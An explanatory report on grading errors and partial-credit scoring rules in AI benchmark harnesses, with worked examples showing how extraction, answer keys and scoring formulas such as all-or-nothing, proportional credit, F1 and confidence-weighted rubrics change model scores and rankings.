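# Grading errors in AI benchmark harnesses: partial credit and the scoring of multi-part answers

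## How a harness turns an answer into a score

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what a model can do. A program called the harness sends each question to the model, reads the reply, compares it with a stored correct answer and computes a score. Marking is fairly simple when the answer is a single number or letter, but many benchmark questions have several parts. The model may have to sort a list of words into four groups, pick every correct option, reproduce ten results from a scientific paper, or repair a program so that all its tests pass. The harness then has to split the reply into pieces, mark each piece and combine the marks into one number. It can make mistakes at any of these steps, and it can also apply a sound rule that readers of the score don't know about.

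Companies rely on benchmark scores when they decide whether and how to release a model. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, a July 2026 post by OpenAI, links benchmark results to decisions under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its own models. OpenAI warns in the post that a flawed test can misrepresent a safety case, the argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. The company had just estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark it had earlier recommended, were broken.

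An item is one question or task in a benchmark. A part is a piece of the answer that the harness checks separately, such as one group of words, one option, one number or one test. The answer key is the stored correct answer or, for programming tasks, the tests used in its place. Inspect, the harness built by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has three components: a dataset of items, a solver that answers them, and a scorer that grades the answers.

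When the model works as an agent, taking many steps and using tools such as a web browser, another program, called the scaffold, carries out its commands. The scaffold helps produce the answer, and the harness grades it. Many developers also call the scaffold a harness, but Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the "evaluation harness" from the "agent harness (or scaffold)".

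### One answer, from prompt to average

Since 2025, Vietnam's school graduation exam has included questions in which candidates judge four statements true or false. *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark for language models built from the official exam papers. One biology question shows how a family inherits two traits, nail-patella syndrome and the ABO blood groups. According to its last statement, a certain couple's first child has a 22.5% chance of having both the syndrome and blood group AB. All four statements are true, so the answer key for this four-part item is true, true, true, true. Suppose a model judges the first three correctly but gets the probability wrong and calls the last statement false.

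The harness first builds the prompt from the question, the figure and usually an instruction about the form of the reply. The model then returns a response, which may be a page of reasoning about chromosome 9 with the four judgements somewhere near the end. In the next step, extraction, the harness looks for the final answer in that text, often with a regular expression (a search pattern that picks out, say, whatever follows the word "Answer"). Some harnesses use a second language model for this step.

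The harness then splits the extracted answer into parts and matches each part to its place in the key. This is easy here because the statements are labelled (a) to (d), but it is harder for an unlabelled list of word groups. The harness compares each part with the key and marks (a), (b) and (c) right and (d) wrong.

The harness then applies a scoring rule, a formula that turns the verdicts on the parts into one score for the item. All-or-nothing scoring gives 1 if every part is right and 0 otherwise, so this answer, with three of its four parts right, earns 0. Proportional credit gives the fraction of parts that are right, which is 0.75. Vietnam's education ministry uses a scale that gives 0.50 for three correct statements and the full point only for four. Both the ministry's scale and proportional credit are forms of partial credit, which is any rule that can give an item a score between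 0 and 1.

Last, the harness averages over items. If the benchmark had just one other item, and the model got all four of its parts right, the results would be these:

| Scoring rule | Item with 3 of 4 parts right | Item with 4 of 4 parts right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Vietnam's official scale | 0.50 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Proportional credit | 0.75 | 1 | 0.875 |

The model wrote the same two answers in every row.

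A score of 0.5 on a single item might mean three parts of four correct on the Vietnamese scale, two of four under proportional credit, or simply "partly right". UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, part of the documentation for Inspect, describes an accuracy measure that can assign 0.5 to any partly correct answer, however many parts the answer has. The same documentation includes an example that reports both the mean and a pass rate, which is the share of items that score at or above some threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, both items in the table pass under either kind of partial credit, so the pass rate is 100%.

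A harness's scoring policy also determines which items count toward the average. In an example from UK AISI's *Scoring Policy*, one right answer, one wrong answer and two unscored items give an accuracy of 0.5, because the average excludes the unscored items.

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of eight cybersecurity benchmarks, write the whole process as a single nested function. Without its subscripts it is

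*S*(*m*) = *A*(*E*(*I*(*m*, *P*(*D*))))

and it reads from the inside out. *D* is the dataset, *P* the prompt, *I* the run of the model *m*, *E* the extraction and scoring, and *A* the aggregation, here the average. The notation makes it plain that the model is only one of the inputs. Someone who changes *E* and leaves everything else alone can move the score without any change in what the model can do. For an answer with several parts, *E* covers four of the steps above: extraction, splitting, comparison and the scoring of the item.

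### Why one benchmark exists in many versions

Evaluators who report scores on the same benchmark usually ran different code. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the companies that build the models, explains why in its newsletter essay *Why benchmarking is hard*. Its example is GPQA-Diamond, a very simple benchmark of 198 science questions with four options each. The original release included code for running it, but evaluators no longer use that code. They want to run many models on many benchmarks through one system, so they rewrite each benchmark to fit that system.

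Harnesses use the same questions and options but different prompts and settings. Epoch AI compared four popular libraries. The prompt in the library from the research group EleutherAI includes an instruction to think step by step. Its default temperature, which controls how random the output is, is 0 for models reached over the internet. OpenAI's simple-evals also includes the step-by-step instruction, but it requires the last line to be in a fixed format and uses a temperature of 0.5. The code that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models has an instruction to give only the letter and uses a temperature of 1.0. Openbench, from the company Groq, uses nearly the same prompt as simple-evals but without the step-by-step instruction.

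Differences between implementations matter little for GPQA-Diamond. When Epoch AI ran gpt-oss with various prompts and temperatures, the average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the differences were not statistically significant. By the usual formula, a score of around 77% on 198 questions has a standard error of about three percentage points, and Epoch AI saw variation of the same size between runs of a single implementation. Developers' published scores also match those from independent runs.

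Setup affects scores more on agent benchmarks. Epoch AI reports that on SWE-bench Verified, in which models fix faults in real software, changing only the scaffold changed scores by up to 11% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model. The scaffold has its effect before grading starts, so a comparison of harnesses has to use the same scaffold throughout.

GPQA-Diamond offers little reassurance about items with several parts, because whoever rewrites it only has to decide how to find one letter. For the Vietnamese exam, they have to decide how to find four judgements, what to do if the model gives only three, and what three correct ones are worth. The original documentation may not settle such questions. Berriche and colleagues recorded nine settings for each of their eight benchmarks, including the extraction and scoring rules, and could not reproduce 44 of the 72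 from documentation alone. There is also no established standard to fall back on. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a call from the US standards agency for comments on a draft guide, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". The comment period ran to March 2026.

### False fails and false passes

A harness can make two kinds of grading error. A false fail is a correct answer, or a correct part of an answer, that the harness marks wrong. A false pass is a wrong, empty or incomplete answer, or part of an answer, that the harness marks right.

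Making a grader stricter to prevent false passes can easily introduce false fails. *Same Outputs, Different Scores* (Hasan and Lwowski, 2026) describes a model that had to decide from a picture whether an industrial part was defective, with the options "Yes" and "No". It replied, "The object is a nail." When the benchmark's grader finds no option letter, it picks the option whose spelling most resembles the reply. Here it picked "Yes", which happened to be correct, so the model got the point without answering the question. A stricter grader that accepts only option letters would have rejected this reply, but it would also mark down a model that correctly answers "No." in words.

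When a question has several parts, the scoring rule determines how much one marking error changes the score. Suppose this time that the model judges all four statements in the Vietnamese question correctly, but the harness misreads the last one. The model loses a quarter of a point under proportional credit, half a point on the ministry's scale, and the whole point under all-or-nothing scoring. If the model had already got another statement wrong, the same misreading would not change its all-or-nothing score, which would already be 0.

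Whether a false pass or a false fail is worse depends on the purpose of the test. A false pass on a test of programming skill overstates the model's ability. On a test of whether a model can break into computer networks, a false fail is probably worse, because it makes a capable model look harmless.

### Bugs, bad keys and choices of rule

A surprising score may come from a bug in the harness, a bad answer key, or a wrong description of a sound scoring rule. People often confuse these causes, though each needs a different fix.

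A bug is code that does not do what the scoring rule says. LegalBench, a benchmark of legal reasoning, contains a task called SARA that asks for an amount of tax and allows some tolerance around the right figure. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) reports that the published scorer deletes decimal points before it looks for a whole number. This turns 1204.50 into 120450, a hundred times too large, so the harness can reject an answer that is within the tolerance. The tax figures in the key are correct, but the code needs to be fixed and the saved answers rescored.

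Bugs of this sort are rarely obvious. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) describes faults, including a grader that never ran, whose output looked like ordinary results. A fault can also arise from the interaction between two pieces of code that each work as designed. According to UK AISI's *custom scorers*, if a scorer returns the word "pass", Inspect doesn't recognize it and by default converts it to 0.0, so correct answers get no credit if the scorer's developer overlooks this.

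A harness can run correctly and still give wrong scores if its answer key is wrong. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu et al., 2025) describes a Thai exam question that asks how many nouns a passage contains. The answer is seven, but the option that should read "7 nouns" reads "3 nouns", probably because the software that converted the scanned page confused two similar Thai numerals. None of the options is correct, so better code for comparing answers would not help. Tests used as the answer key can be wrong too. Anthropic mentions a kind of task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, that told the agent to write a script without saying where to save it, although the tests looked in one particular place. Tests like that produce false fails. OpenAI points out that tests can also produce false passes when they check too little of the requested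 work.

A correctly calculated score can still mislead if its label is too vague. Each prompt in the IFEval benchmark contains one or more checkable instructions, such as to use no commas, highlight at least three sections or keep to a certain length. UK AISI's *IFEval* page describes accuracy by prompt and by instruction, each in a strict and a loose version. If every prompt had three instructions and a model always followed exactly two, its accuracy would be 0% by prompt and 67% by instruction, and both figures would be correct. In EvalScope, another harness, the main score is strict accuracy by prompt. Without a more exact label, readers may wrongly compare a reported "IFEval: 67%" with that score.

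Auditors tend to look for only the first two causes. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent failures into model errors, grader errors (a correct answer marked wrong) and benchmark errors (a defective question or reference solution). *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) uses a similar division for five benchmarks in which agents operate websites and other software. It found that 15.3% of the fail verdicts it audited were wrong, 10.7% because the evaluator rejected acceptable work and 4.7% because the task was broken (the parts do not add up exactly because of rounding). Because the sample was small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to 22%, and the rate among fails does not measure how many passes were wrong. Neither scheme has a category for a sound rule with a misleading name, presumably because both examine one verdict at a time,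 and the name misleads only when someone compares totals.

It can be hard to tell a bug in a harness from a poor scoring rule. Truong and colleagues also found an arithmetic question about the price of popsicles and ice cream for which "$7" counted as correct and "$7.00" did not. This was a bug if the harness was supposed to compare amounts, but if it was supposed to compare characters, the code worked as intended and the rule was poor. Telling which requires knowing what the benchmark's creators intended, and often they never wrote it down. Berriche and colleagues list partial credit among the decisions that nobody can reliably recover from a benchmark's released files. If a harness gives 0 to an answer with three of four parts correct, an outsider can't tell from the code alone whether that is a mistake or a deliberate policy.

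## The scoring rules and what each one pays for

Different partial-credit rules can give very different scores to the same answer. The differences are largest for questions that ask the model to select every correct option, where an answer can leave out a correct option, include a wrong one, or do both. The rules differ mainly in how much each mistake lowers the score, and under some rules one of the two mistakes doesn't lower it at all.

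### Selecting every correct option

Suppose a question has six options, A to F, of which A, C, D and F are correct. A cautious model selects A, C and D. A less careful model selects all four correct options and B. A third model selects all six. In the formulas below, *n* is the number of options (here 6), *t* is the number of correct options (here 4), and *h* and *w* are the numbers of correct and wrong options the model selected.

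| Rule | Formula | A, C, D | A, B, C, D, F | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-or-nothing | 1 if *h* = *t* and *w* = 0, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional credit | (*h* + *n* − *t* − *w*) / *n* | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Recall only | *h* / *t* | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Cancelling rule | *h* / *t* if *w* = 0, otherwise 0 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| Half credit | 1 if exact, 0.5 if incomplete | 0.50 | 0 or 0.50 | 0 or 0.50 |
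| Jaccard | *h* / (*t* + *w*) | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| F1 | 2*h* / (*t* + *h* + *w*) | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| Penalised F1 | 1 if exact, otherwise 0.6 × 2*h* / (*t* + *h* + 6*w*) | 0.51 | 0.34 | 0.24 |
| Half-point scale | 1 if no part is wrong, 0.5 if one is, otherwise 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Recall with deductions | *h* / *t* − *w* / (*n* − *t*) | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0 |

Proportional credit treats each option as a part, which the model gets right by selecting a correct option or leaving out a wrong one. The two answers with a single mistake therefore tie at 0.83. Even a blank answer scores 0.33 on this question, and it would score 0.9 on a question with ten options and one correct answer.

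Recall is the share of the correct options that the model found. Proportional credit becomes recall if only the four correct options count as parts, so a harness's documentation can describe either rule as "the fraction of parts right". But under recall a wrong selection doesn't lower the score, and the model that selects everything gets full marks. People over-select too. *INPRESS*, a survey of what 303 respondents knew about invasive pressure monitoring, includes a question with an average score of 0.82 when only correct selections count and 0.16 when wrong selections count against the respondent.

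At the other extreme, a single wrong option can cancel all the credit. *SPM-Bench* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines this rule for a benchmark of 2,703 questions about microscope images, to avoid giving credit for lucky guesses mixed with misinformation. A model that picks three of the four correct options and nothing else gets 0.75, while one that picks all four and also B, which is wrong, gets 0.

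Half credit is a coarser rule. In *INS-ActBench*, a benchmark of actuarial work, Chen, Lin and Xu (2026) score multiple-answer case questions all-or-nothing and then rescore them with half credit for "partially selected correct options". They don't specify what happens when the model also selects a wrong option, so the table has two values. Every model's score rose under half credit, and they infer that models leave out correct options more often than they pick wrong ones. The rise supports that inference only if a wrong pick cancels the half credit, because otherwise answers with wrong picks could also have raised the scores.

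Jaccard and F1 both measure the overlap between the model's selection and the key. Jaccard divides the number of options that appear in both by the number that appear in either. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, where precision is the share of the selected options that are correct. If *J* is the Jaccard score, F1 equals 2*J* / (1 + *J*), so the two always rank answers to the same question in the same order, but F1 is higher for any partly correct answer. Neither gives credit for leaving out wrong options. In the table, both score the answer with the extra B higher than the cautious one.

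Xiao and colleagues think that F1 is too generous to models that select too many options. Their own rule, SIP-F1 (the penalised F1 in the table), counts each wrong option six times and multiplies any imperfect score by 0.6. They chose these values so that any answer with a wrong option would score below "the most conservative, correct partial answer". This works when two options are correct, since one correct option alone scores 0.40 and both plus a wrong one score 0.24. They point out that, with three correct options, selecting only two of them scores 0.48, while selecting all three and a wrong one scores 0.30. But the most cautious answer, one correct option alone, also scores 0.30, so it only ties. With four correct options, as in the table, selecting only A scores 0.24, less than the 0.34 for selecting B along with all the correct options. A weaker version of the claim still holds here,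 since selecting two correct options and no wrong ones scores 0.40.

### When it pays to add another option

The table shows scores for finished answers, but a model has to choose its answer without seeing the key. Suppose it assigns probability 1 to A, C and D being correct along with exactly one other option, and probability *p* to that option being F. Whether it should add F depends on the scoring rule.

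Under recall it should add F however small *p* is, because a wrong pick doesn't lower the score. It should also add F under all-or-nothing scoring, because three options alone are certain to score 0. Under proportional credit, it should add F when *p* is above 0.5. Under F1, stopping at three options scores 6/7, adding the right one scores 1 and adding a wrong one scores 3/4, so it should add F when *p* is above 3/7, or about 0.43. For Jaccard the threshold is 0.375.

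The cancelling rule favours caution much more strongly. A wrong pick here forfeits the 0.75 that the model already has, so *p* must be above 0.75 to justify the pick. In general, if *m* options are certain to be right and the model considers one extra option at a time, it should add another only if that option's probability of being right exceeds *m* / (*m* + 1), a threshold that rises with *m*.

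SIP-F1 encourages more guessing than its purpose suggests. Stopping at three options scores 0.51, a correct fourth option raises the score to 1, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.28. Adding a fourth option therefore raises the expected score whenever *p* is above about 0.33. This threshold is lower than under ordinary F1 because SIP-F1 rewards a perfect answer so heavily. SIP-F1 does discourage hedging. If the model can't decide between B and F and selects both, it scores 0.34. Ordinary F1 gives that hedge 0.89, slightly more than the expected 0.875 from picking one of the two at random.

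These incentives matter only if the prompt states the rule or the developers trained the model under a similar one. Chen and colleagues state in the prompt that any missing, extra or incorrect option means zero credit. That is fair for all-or-nothing scoring, but it complicates the half-credit comparison, because the prompt gave the models no incentive to maximise half credit.

### What a guesser earns

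The guessing floor is the score that a model can expect without reading the questions. For true/false parts it follows from a short calculation. Suppose an item has *k* independent statements and the model flips a coin for each. It gets any one statement right with probability 1/2, so it gets all of them right with probability

(1/2) × (1/2) × … × (1/2) = (1/2)<sup>*k*</sup>

and this is its expected score under all-or-nothing scoring. Under proportional credit each statement is worth 1/*k*, and the guesser expects half of that from each. Adding up *k* statements gives

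*k* × (1/*k*) × (1/2) = 1/2

whatever the number of statements. The floors for a four-statement question like those in the Vietnamese exam are therefore 0.0625 and 0.5. The half-point scale lies between them. It adds half a point for each of the *k* ways of making exactly one mistake, which gives (1 + *k*/2) / 2<sup>*k*</sup>, or about 0.19 for four statements.

A model can guess by always answering "true". If 60% of a benchmark's statements are true, it scores 0.6 under proportional credit. If true and false statements are also mixed at random across four-statement items, it scores 0.6<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.13, under all-or-nothing scoring, which is about twice the score from flipping coins. It would get full marks on the biology question about nail-patella syndrome, where all four statements are true.

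Guessing also changes the score of someone who knows part of the material. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* (Kanzow, Schmidt and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a test with five options per question and one correct answer. A student who knows half of the answers and guesses the rest scores 60% on average, because a fifth of the guesses succeed. Now suppose a question has four independent true/false statements, and someone knows each answer with probability one half and otherwise guesses. They get 75% of the statements right on average, so their expected score under proportional credit is 0.75, well above the 50% they know. Under all-or-nothing scoring it is 0.75<sup>4</sup>, or 0.32, which is well below 50%.

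Guessing is a much smaller problem when the parts are numbers. One INS-ActBench spreadsheet task requires an annual inflation rate for each of 192 months. The harness gives proportional credit by averaging the accuracy of the cells, with a relative tolerance of 0.2%, but a model that fills the column with arbitrary numbers will still score close to zero.

### Rules from human exams

Exam researchers worked on these problems long before language models existed. The psychologist Lee Cronbach wrote a note on multiple true/false questions in 1939, and by then researchers had been proposing penalties for wrong answers for almost two decades. According to the review *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, Gates described a rule in 1921 that deducts two points for each wrong answer to a two-choice question, and Wood described one in 1923 that deducts three. If a right answer earns one point,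 someone who guesses at random expects to lose half a point per question under Gates's rule and a full point under Wood's.

A milder penalty can make the average score from random guessing exactly zero. *Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification*, a simulation study, includes the standard version, formula scoring, which gives 1 point for a correct answer to a five-option question and deducts 0.25 for a wrong one. A random guesser gains 1 point a fifth of the time and loses 0.25 the rest of the time, which averages to zero.

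In 1942 Cronbach described a rule with unequal penalties. The penalty is 62/38 of a point (about 1.63) for marking a true statement as false, but only 38/62 (about 0.61) for marking a false statement as true. These penalties remove the advantage of guessing for someone who answers "true" 62% of the time. On true statements this guesser gains 0.62 points on average and loses 0.38 × 62/38, which is also 0.62. On false statements the average gain and loss are both 0.38. A correction that assumes "true" and "false" guesses are equally likely would not balance this guesser's gains and losses. A benchmark author could set penalties in the same way for a model with a known preference for "true".

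Negative marks are now uncommon, at least in some fields. *Use of Multiple-Choice Items in Summative Examinations*, a survey of German dental schools, found none that used them and no common rule for scoring questions with several correct options. Kanzow and colleagues advise against rules that can produce negative scores, for legal reasons that concern students' rights and have no obvious counterpart for a language model. Of the rules they list, recall with deductions seems particularly useful for benchmarks. For a question with *n* options, *t* of them correct, it adds 1/*t* for each correct option selected and subtracts 1/(*n* − *t*) for each wrong one. Selecting every option therefore earns 0, and selecting options by coin flip earns 0 on average.

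Other exam rules award credit in a few fixed steps. The half-point scale, also called the Vorkauf method, gives 1 point if every statement is right, 0.5 if exactly one is wrong and 0 otherwise. Vietnam's official scale is similar but has more steps. *The Relation Between Students’ Theoretical Knowledge and Practical Skills in Endodontics* describes the use of the half-point scale in dental exams. Those exams use another scale for "Pick-N" questions, in which students know how many options are correct. This scale, based on a 2011 proposal by Bauer and colleagues, gives full credit for finding all the correct options and half credit for finding at least half of them.

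That scale counts only correct selections, so students who could select every option would get full marks. In the exams that Kanzow and colleagues studied, the software prevented students from selecting more options than there were correct answers. When a student selects exactly that number, recall, precision and F1 are equal. Benchmark designers who want to use recall could add the same safeguard by stating the number of correct options and rejecting answers that select more.

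Kanzow and colleagues collected 41 scoring rules from the literature and applied all but one to the same exam answers. For 828 answers to multiple true/false questions, the average score was 0.51 under all-or-nothing scoring, 0.68 on the half-point scale and 0.86 under proportional credit. Across all the rules applied, the average ranged from 0.02 to 0.96. The lowest average came from a rule that gives a point for each perfect answer and subtracts one for each imperfect answer. Since 51.2% of the answers were perfect and 48.8% were not, the average was 0.512 − 0.488 = 0.024.

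For the 1,931 answers to Pick-N questions, all-or-nothing scoring and the half-point scale both averaged 0.752. This is probably because a wrong selection in this format replaces a correct one, so mistakes usually come in pairs. An answer can have exactly one mistake only if the student selects too few options, and the software warned against that. A step scale that works as a compromise for true/false statements may therefore make no practical difference when the parts depend on each other.

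Schmidt, Raupach and colleagues (2021) reviewed the scoring rules for multiple true/false questions and found no consensus on the ideal one. Kanzow and colleagues report that the most frequent recommendation is to count every correct judgement, including the rejection of false statements, rather than only the true statements that the student marked as true. In this report's terms, that favours proportional credit over recall.

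### Weighted rubrics and gates

For open-ended answers, a benchmark's authors often write a rubric, a list of criteria that a human or another language model checks one at a time. If criterion *i* has weight *w<sub>i</sub>* and the answer earns *s<sub>i</sub>* on it, between 0 and 1, the usual score is

Σ *w<sub>i</sub>s<sub>i</sub>* / Σ *w<sub>i</sub>*

A rubric with equal weights and only pass or fail verdicts gives proportional credit. The choice of criteria then matters as much as the formula. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026), an 820-problem benchmark from Meta, includes a puzzle about crossing a river with a wolf, a goat, a cabbage and a dove. The answer is three crossings. The rubric has one criterion for that answer and three for the reasoning: ruling out one crossing, ruling out two, and showing how three would work. A model that replies only "three" meets one of the four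 criteria and gets at most 0.25, although a harness that compared only final answers would give it full marks.

Rubrics also have guessing floors. Another GIM problem shows a maze and asks for the sequence of left and right turns that leads to a green circle. Five criteria cover the five turns, and a sixth requires a numbered list. A model that knew only the number of turns could guess each one at random, write them as a numbered list and meet 3.5 of the 6 criteria on average, for a score of 0.58. If it wrote "turn right" five times, it would score 0.83, because four of the five correct turns are to the right. The four leading models that Patel and colleagues tested averaged 0.34. Patel and colleagues think the partial scores show that models often get the first few turns right before losing their orientation, but with only two options per turn, some of those turns would be right by luck.

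A weighted average lets good work on one criterion make up for failure on another, which may be unacceptable. If an agent updates a customer's record correctly but deletes every other customer's record, it shouldn't get most of the marks just because the update was accurate and the formatting was tidy. A gate prevents this by multiplying the weighted average by *g*, which is 1 if the answer passes every mandatory criterion and 0 otherwise. When every criterion is mandatory and each verdict is pass or fail, this becomes all-or-nothing scoring.

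*AdaRubric* (2026), a method for evaluating agents, uses a language model to score each step of the agent's work from 1 to 5 on several dimensions. The evaluator can then combine the steps by a weighted mean, a geometric mean or the minimum. For steps that score 5, 5, 5 and 1, an equally weighted mean is 4, the geometric mean is about 3.3 and the minimum is 1. *AdaRubric* recommends the minimum for safety-critical tasks in which any failed step is disqualifying. The minimum is stricter than a gate because every step is mandatory, but milder because one mediocre step lowers the score to that step's level instead of to zero.

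### Confidence as a weight

GIM's formula has a further ingredient. For each criterion, the language model that acts as judge returns a score *s<sub>i</sub>* and its confidence in that score, *c<sub>i</sub>*, also between 0 and 1. The score for an answer with *n* criteria is

(1/*n*) Σ *s<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>*

Patel and colleagues call this a confidence-weighted average, but a weighted average normally divides by the sum of the weights, here Σ *c<sub>i</sub>*. They divide by the number of criteria, in both the main text and the appendix, so a fully correct answer can score below 1. If an answer meets all six criteria and the judge reports a confidence of 0.9 on each, it scores 0.9. The same happens on the 292 GIM problems without a rubric, where the judge compares a single answer with the key.

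The judge's doubt can only lower the score, because a failed criterion contributes 0 however confident the judge is. If a confidence of 0.6 meant a 60% chance that the verdict was right, a criterion failed at that confidence would have a 40% chance of having been met, and the formula doesn't account for that.

Dividing by total confidence would fix the problem with perfect answers, but low-confidence failures would then barely lower the score. Suppose an answer clearly meets five criteria, with confidence 1 on each, and the judge marks the sixth as failed with a confidence of only 0.2. GIM's formula gives 5/6, or 0.83, while dividing by total confidence gives 5/5.2, or 0.96. It may be better to leave confidence out of the score and use it to choose which verdicts a person should check.

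GIM limits the damage by rewriting criteria on which judges repeatedly reported low confidence. Its main ranking also comes from a statistical model that estimates each problem's difficulty and each judge's leniency, so judges' doubt should have little effect on the order of the AI models if it affects them all equally. Doubt could still hurt a model that gives correct but unusual answers, if those answers make the judge less certain.

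The effect is harder to dismiss in GIM's test of whether models have nearly solved the benchmark. The strongest model averages exactly 1.0 over repeated runs on about 39% of the problems, and Patel and colleagues conclude that no model is close to solving them all. But an average of exactly 1.0 requires full confidence on every criterion in every run. If the judges' verdicts are accurate, the model consistently gets at least 39% of the problems right, and possibly more.

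AdaRubric's default formula has the same flaw. It multiplies each step's score by the judge's confidence and by a weight that can favour later steps, but divides only by the sum of the step weights. Low confidence means something different here. It marks steps that have little to do with the dimension being scored, such as a step of pure reasoning when the dimension is tool-use accuracy. Suppose an agent takes two equally weighted steps and gets 5 out of 5 on both, with confidences of 1 and 0.1. Its score is (5 + 0.5) / 2, or 2.75, so the irrelevant step almost halves a perfect result. AdaRubric justifies confidence weighting with the Gauss–Markov theorem, which identifies the most precise linear estimate among those that are right on average. Such an estimate is right on average only if the weights on the scores add up to 1, and in this example they add up to 0.55.

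## How the choice of rule changes scores and rankings

A stricter scoring rule lowers most models' scores, but not all by the same amount. Two models that make the same number of mistakes can get different scores under all-or-nothing scoring if one makes its mistakes in a few items and the other spreads them over many. Changing the rule can therefore change the ranking even when the answers stay the same.

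### From part accuracy to the all-correct rate

Suppose every item has *k* parts and a model gets a fraction *a* of all the parts right. Its average score under proportional credit is *a*. Its average under all-or-nothing scoring is *c*, the fraction of items with every part right, which can vary for the same *a*.

The upper limit is *a* itself. On any one item, all-or-nothing scoring gives 1 when proportional credit gives 1, and 0 when proportional credit gives anything less. It never gives more, so its average can't be higher either. The lower limit comes from counting mistakes. The model makes *k*(1 − *a*) mistakes per item on average, and every imperfect item contains at least one of them, so the share of imperfect items is at most *k*(1 − *a*). Together these give

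max(0, 1 − *k*(1 − *a*)) ≤ *c* ≤ *a*

The rate is highest when every imperfect item is wrong in all its parts, and lowest when the mistakes are spread across as many items as possible. If each of an item's *k* parts has the same chance *a* of being right, and mistakes on different parts are independent, the expected rate is *a*<sup>*k*</sup>.

| Part accuracy | Parts per item | Lowest possible | Independent errors | Highest possible |
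|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 4 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.80 | 10 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.95 |
| 0.99 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

For a strong model, independent errors give a rate close to the lower limit, because rare mistakes seldom occur in the same item. All-or-nothing scoring then multiplies the error rate by nearly *k*. With ten parts per item, a model that gets 1% of the parts wrong fails almost 10% of the items. For a weaker model, the limits are too wide to be much use.

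Since *a*<sup>*k*</sup> rises with *a*, switching between these two rules wouldn't change the expected order of models whose errors were all independent in this sense. Changes in order come from chance or from clustering, where mistakes fall on the same items more often than independence predicts. Some changes in order are impossible. On four-part items, a model with a part accuracy of 0.99 has an all-correct rate of at least 0.96, so it stays ahead of any model whose part accuracy is below 0.96.

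Clustering also appears when some questions are harder than others, so it doesn't necessarily reflect anything special about the model. Suppose a model gets every part right on the easy half of a benchmark and 85.2% of the parts right on the hard half, where its errors are independent. Its overall part accuracy is 0.926, and its all-correct rate on four-part items is about 0.76, compared with 0.735 if all the questions were equally hard.

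Nguyen and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-27B, an open model, on the Vietnamese school exam and found a part accuracy of 0.926. With four statements per question, its all-correct rate had to lie between 0.704 and 0.926. The actual rate was 0.810, so its mistakes clustered within questions more than they would have if they were independent.

Only one pattern of errors fits the published accuracy, all-correct rate and average mark. There were 84 such questions, with four statements each, and the model got 25 of the 336 statements wrong. It got 68 questions fully right, made one mistake on 11 questions and two mistakes on three, and got all four statements wrong on the remaining two.

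Those last two questions are suspicious, because independent mistakes at this error rate would make all four statements wrong in only about one question in 33,000. Nguyen and colleagues mention that some answers from the open models were unreadable or hit a length limit, and the harness gave these no credit. Such answers affected two of the 84 questions, probably the two that Qwen3.5-27B got entirely wrong. If so, its all-correct rate on the other 82 was 0.829, compared with the 0.808 expected from independent errors. With a standard error of about 0.04, that gap could easily be chance. Most of the apparent clustering may therefore come from two answers that the harness couldn't grade, rather than from what the model knew.

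### Marks on the Vietnamese exam

On the ministry's scale, a candidate earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1.00 points on a four-statement question for zero to four correct judgements. This is 0.15 less than proportional credit would give for one correct judgement, 0.25 less for two or three, and the same for none or four. Nguyen and colleagues call the average difference per question the shortfall.

They gave eight models 632 items from 21 official exams in 11 subjects, set in 2025 and 2026, and marked the answers by the ministry's own rules. Four-statement questions appear in every subject except English and carry 4 of an exam's 10 points. The models did as follows on those questions:

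| Model | Statements right | Official mark per question | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.973 | 0.949 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.967 | 0.948 | 0.020 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.935 | 0.881 | 0.054 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.926 | 0.884 | 0.042 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.920 | 0.867 | 0.052 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.896 | 0.830 | 0.066 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.842 | 0.735 | 0.108 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 0.756 | 0.597 | 0.159 |

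The shortfall mostly grows as accuracy falls, but not at every step. Claude Sonnet 5 judged three more of the 336 statements correctly than Qwen3.5-27B, yet its official mark was a quarter of a point lower out of 84. Nguyen and colleagues use such cases to argue that accuracy can't predict the official mark. They are right about the arithmetic, but these differences are too small to establish which model is better.

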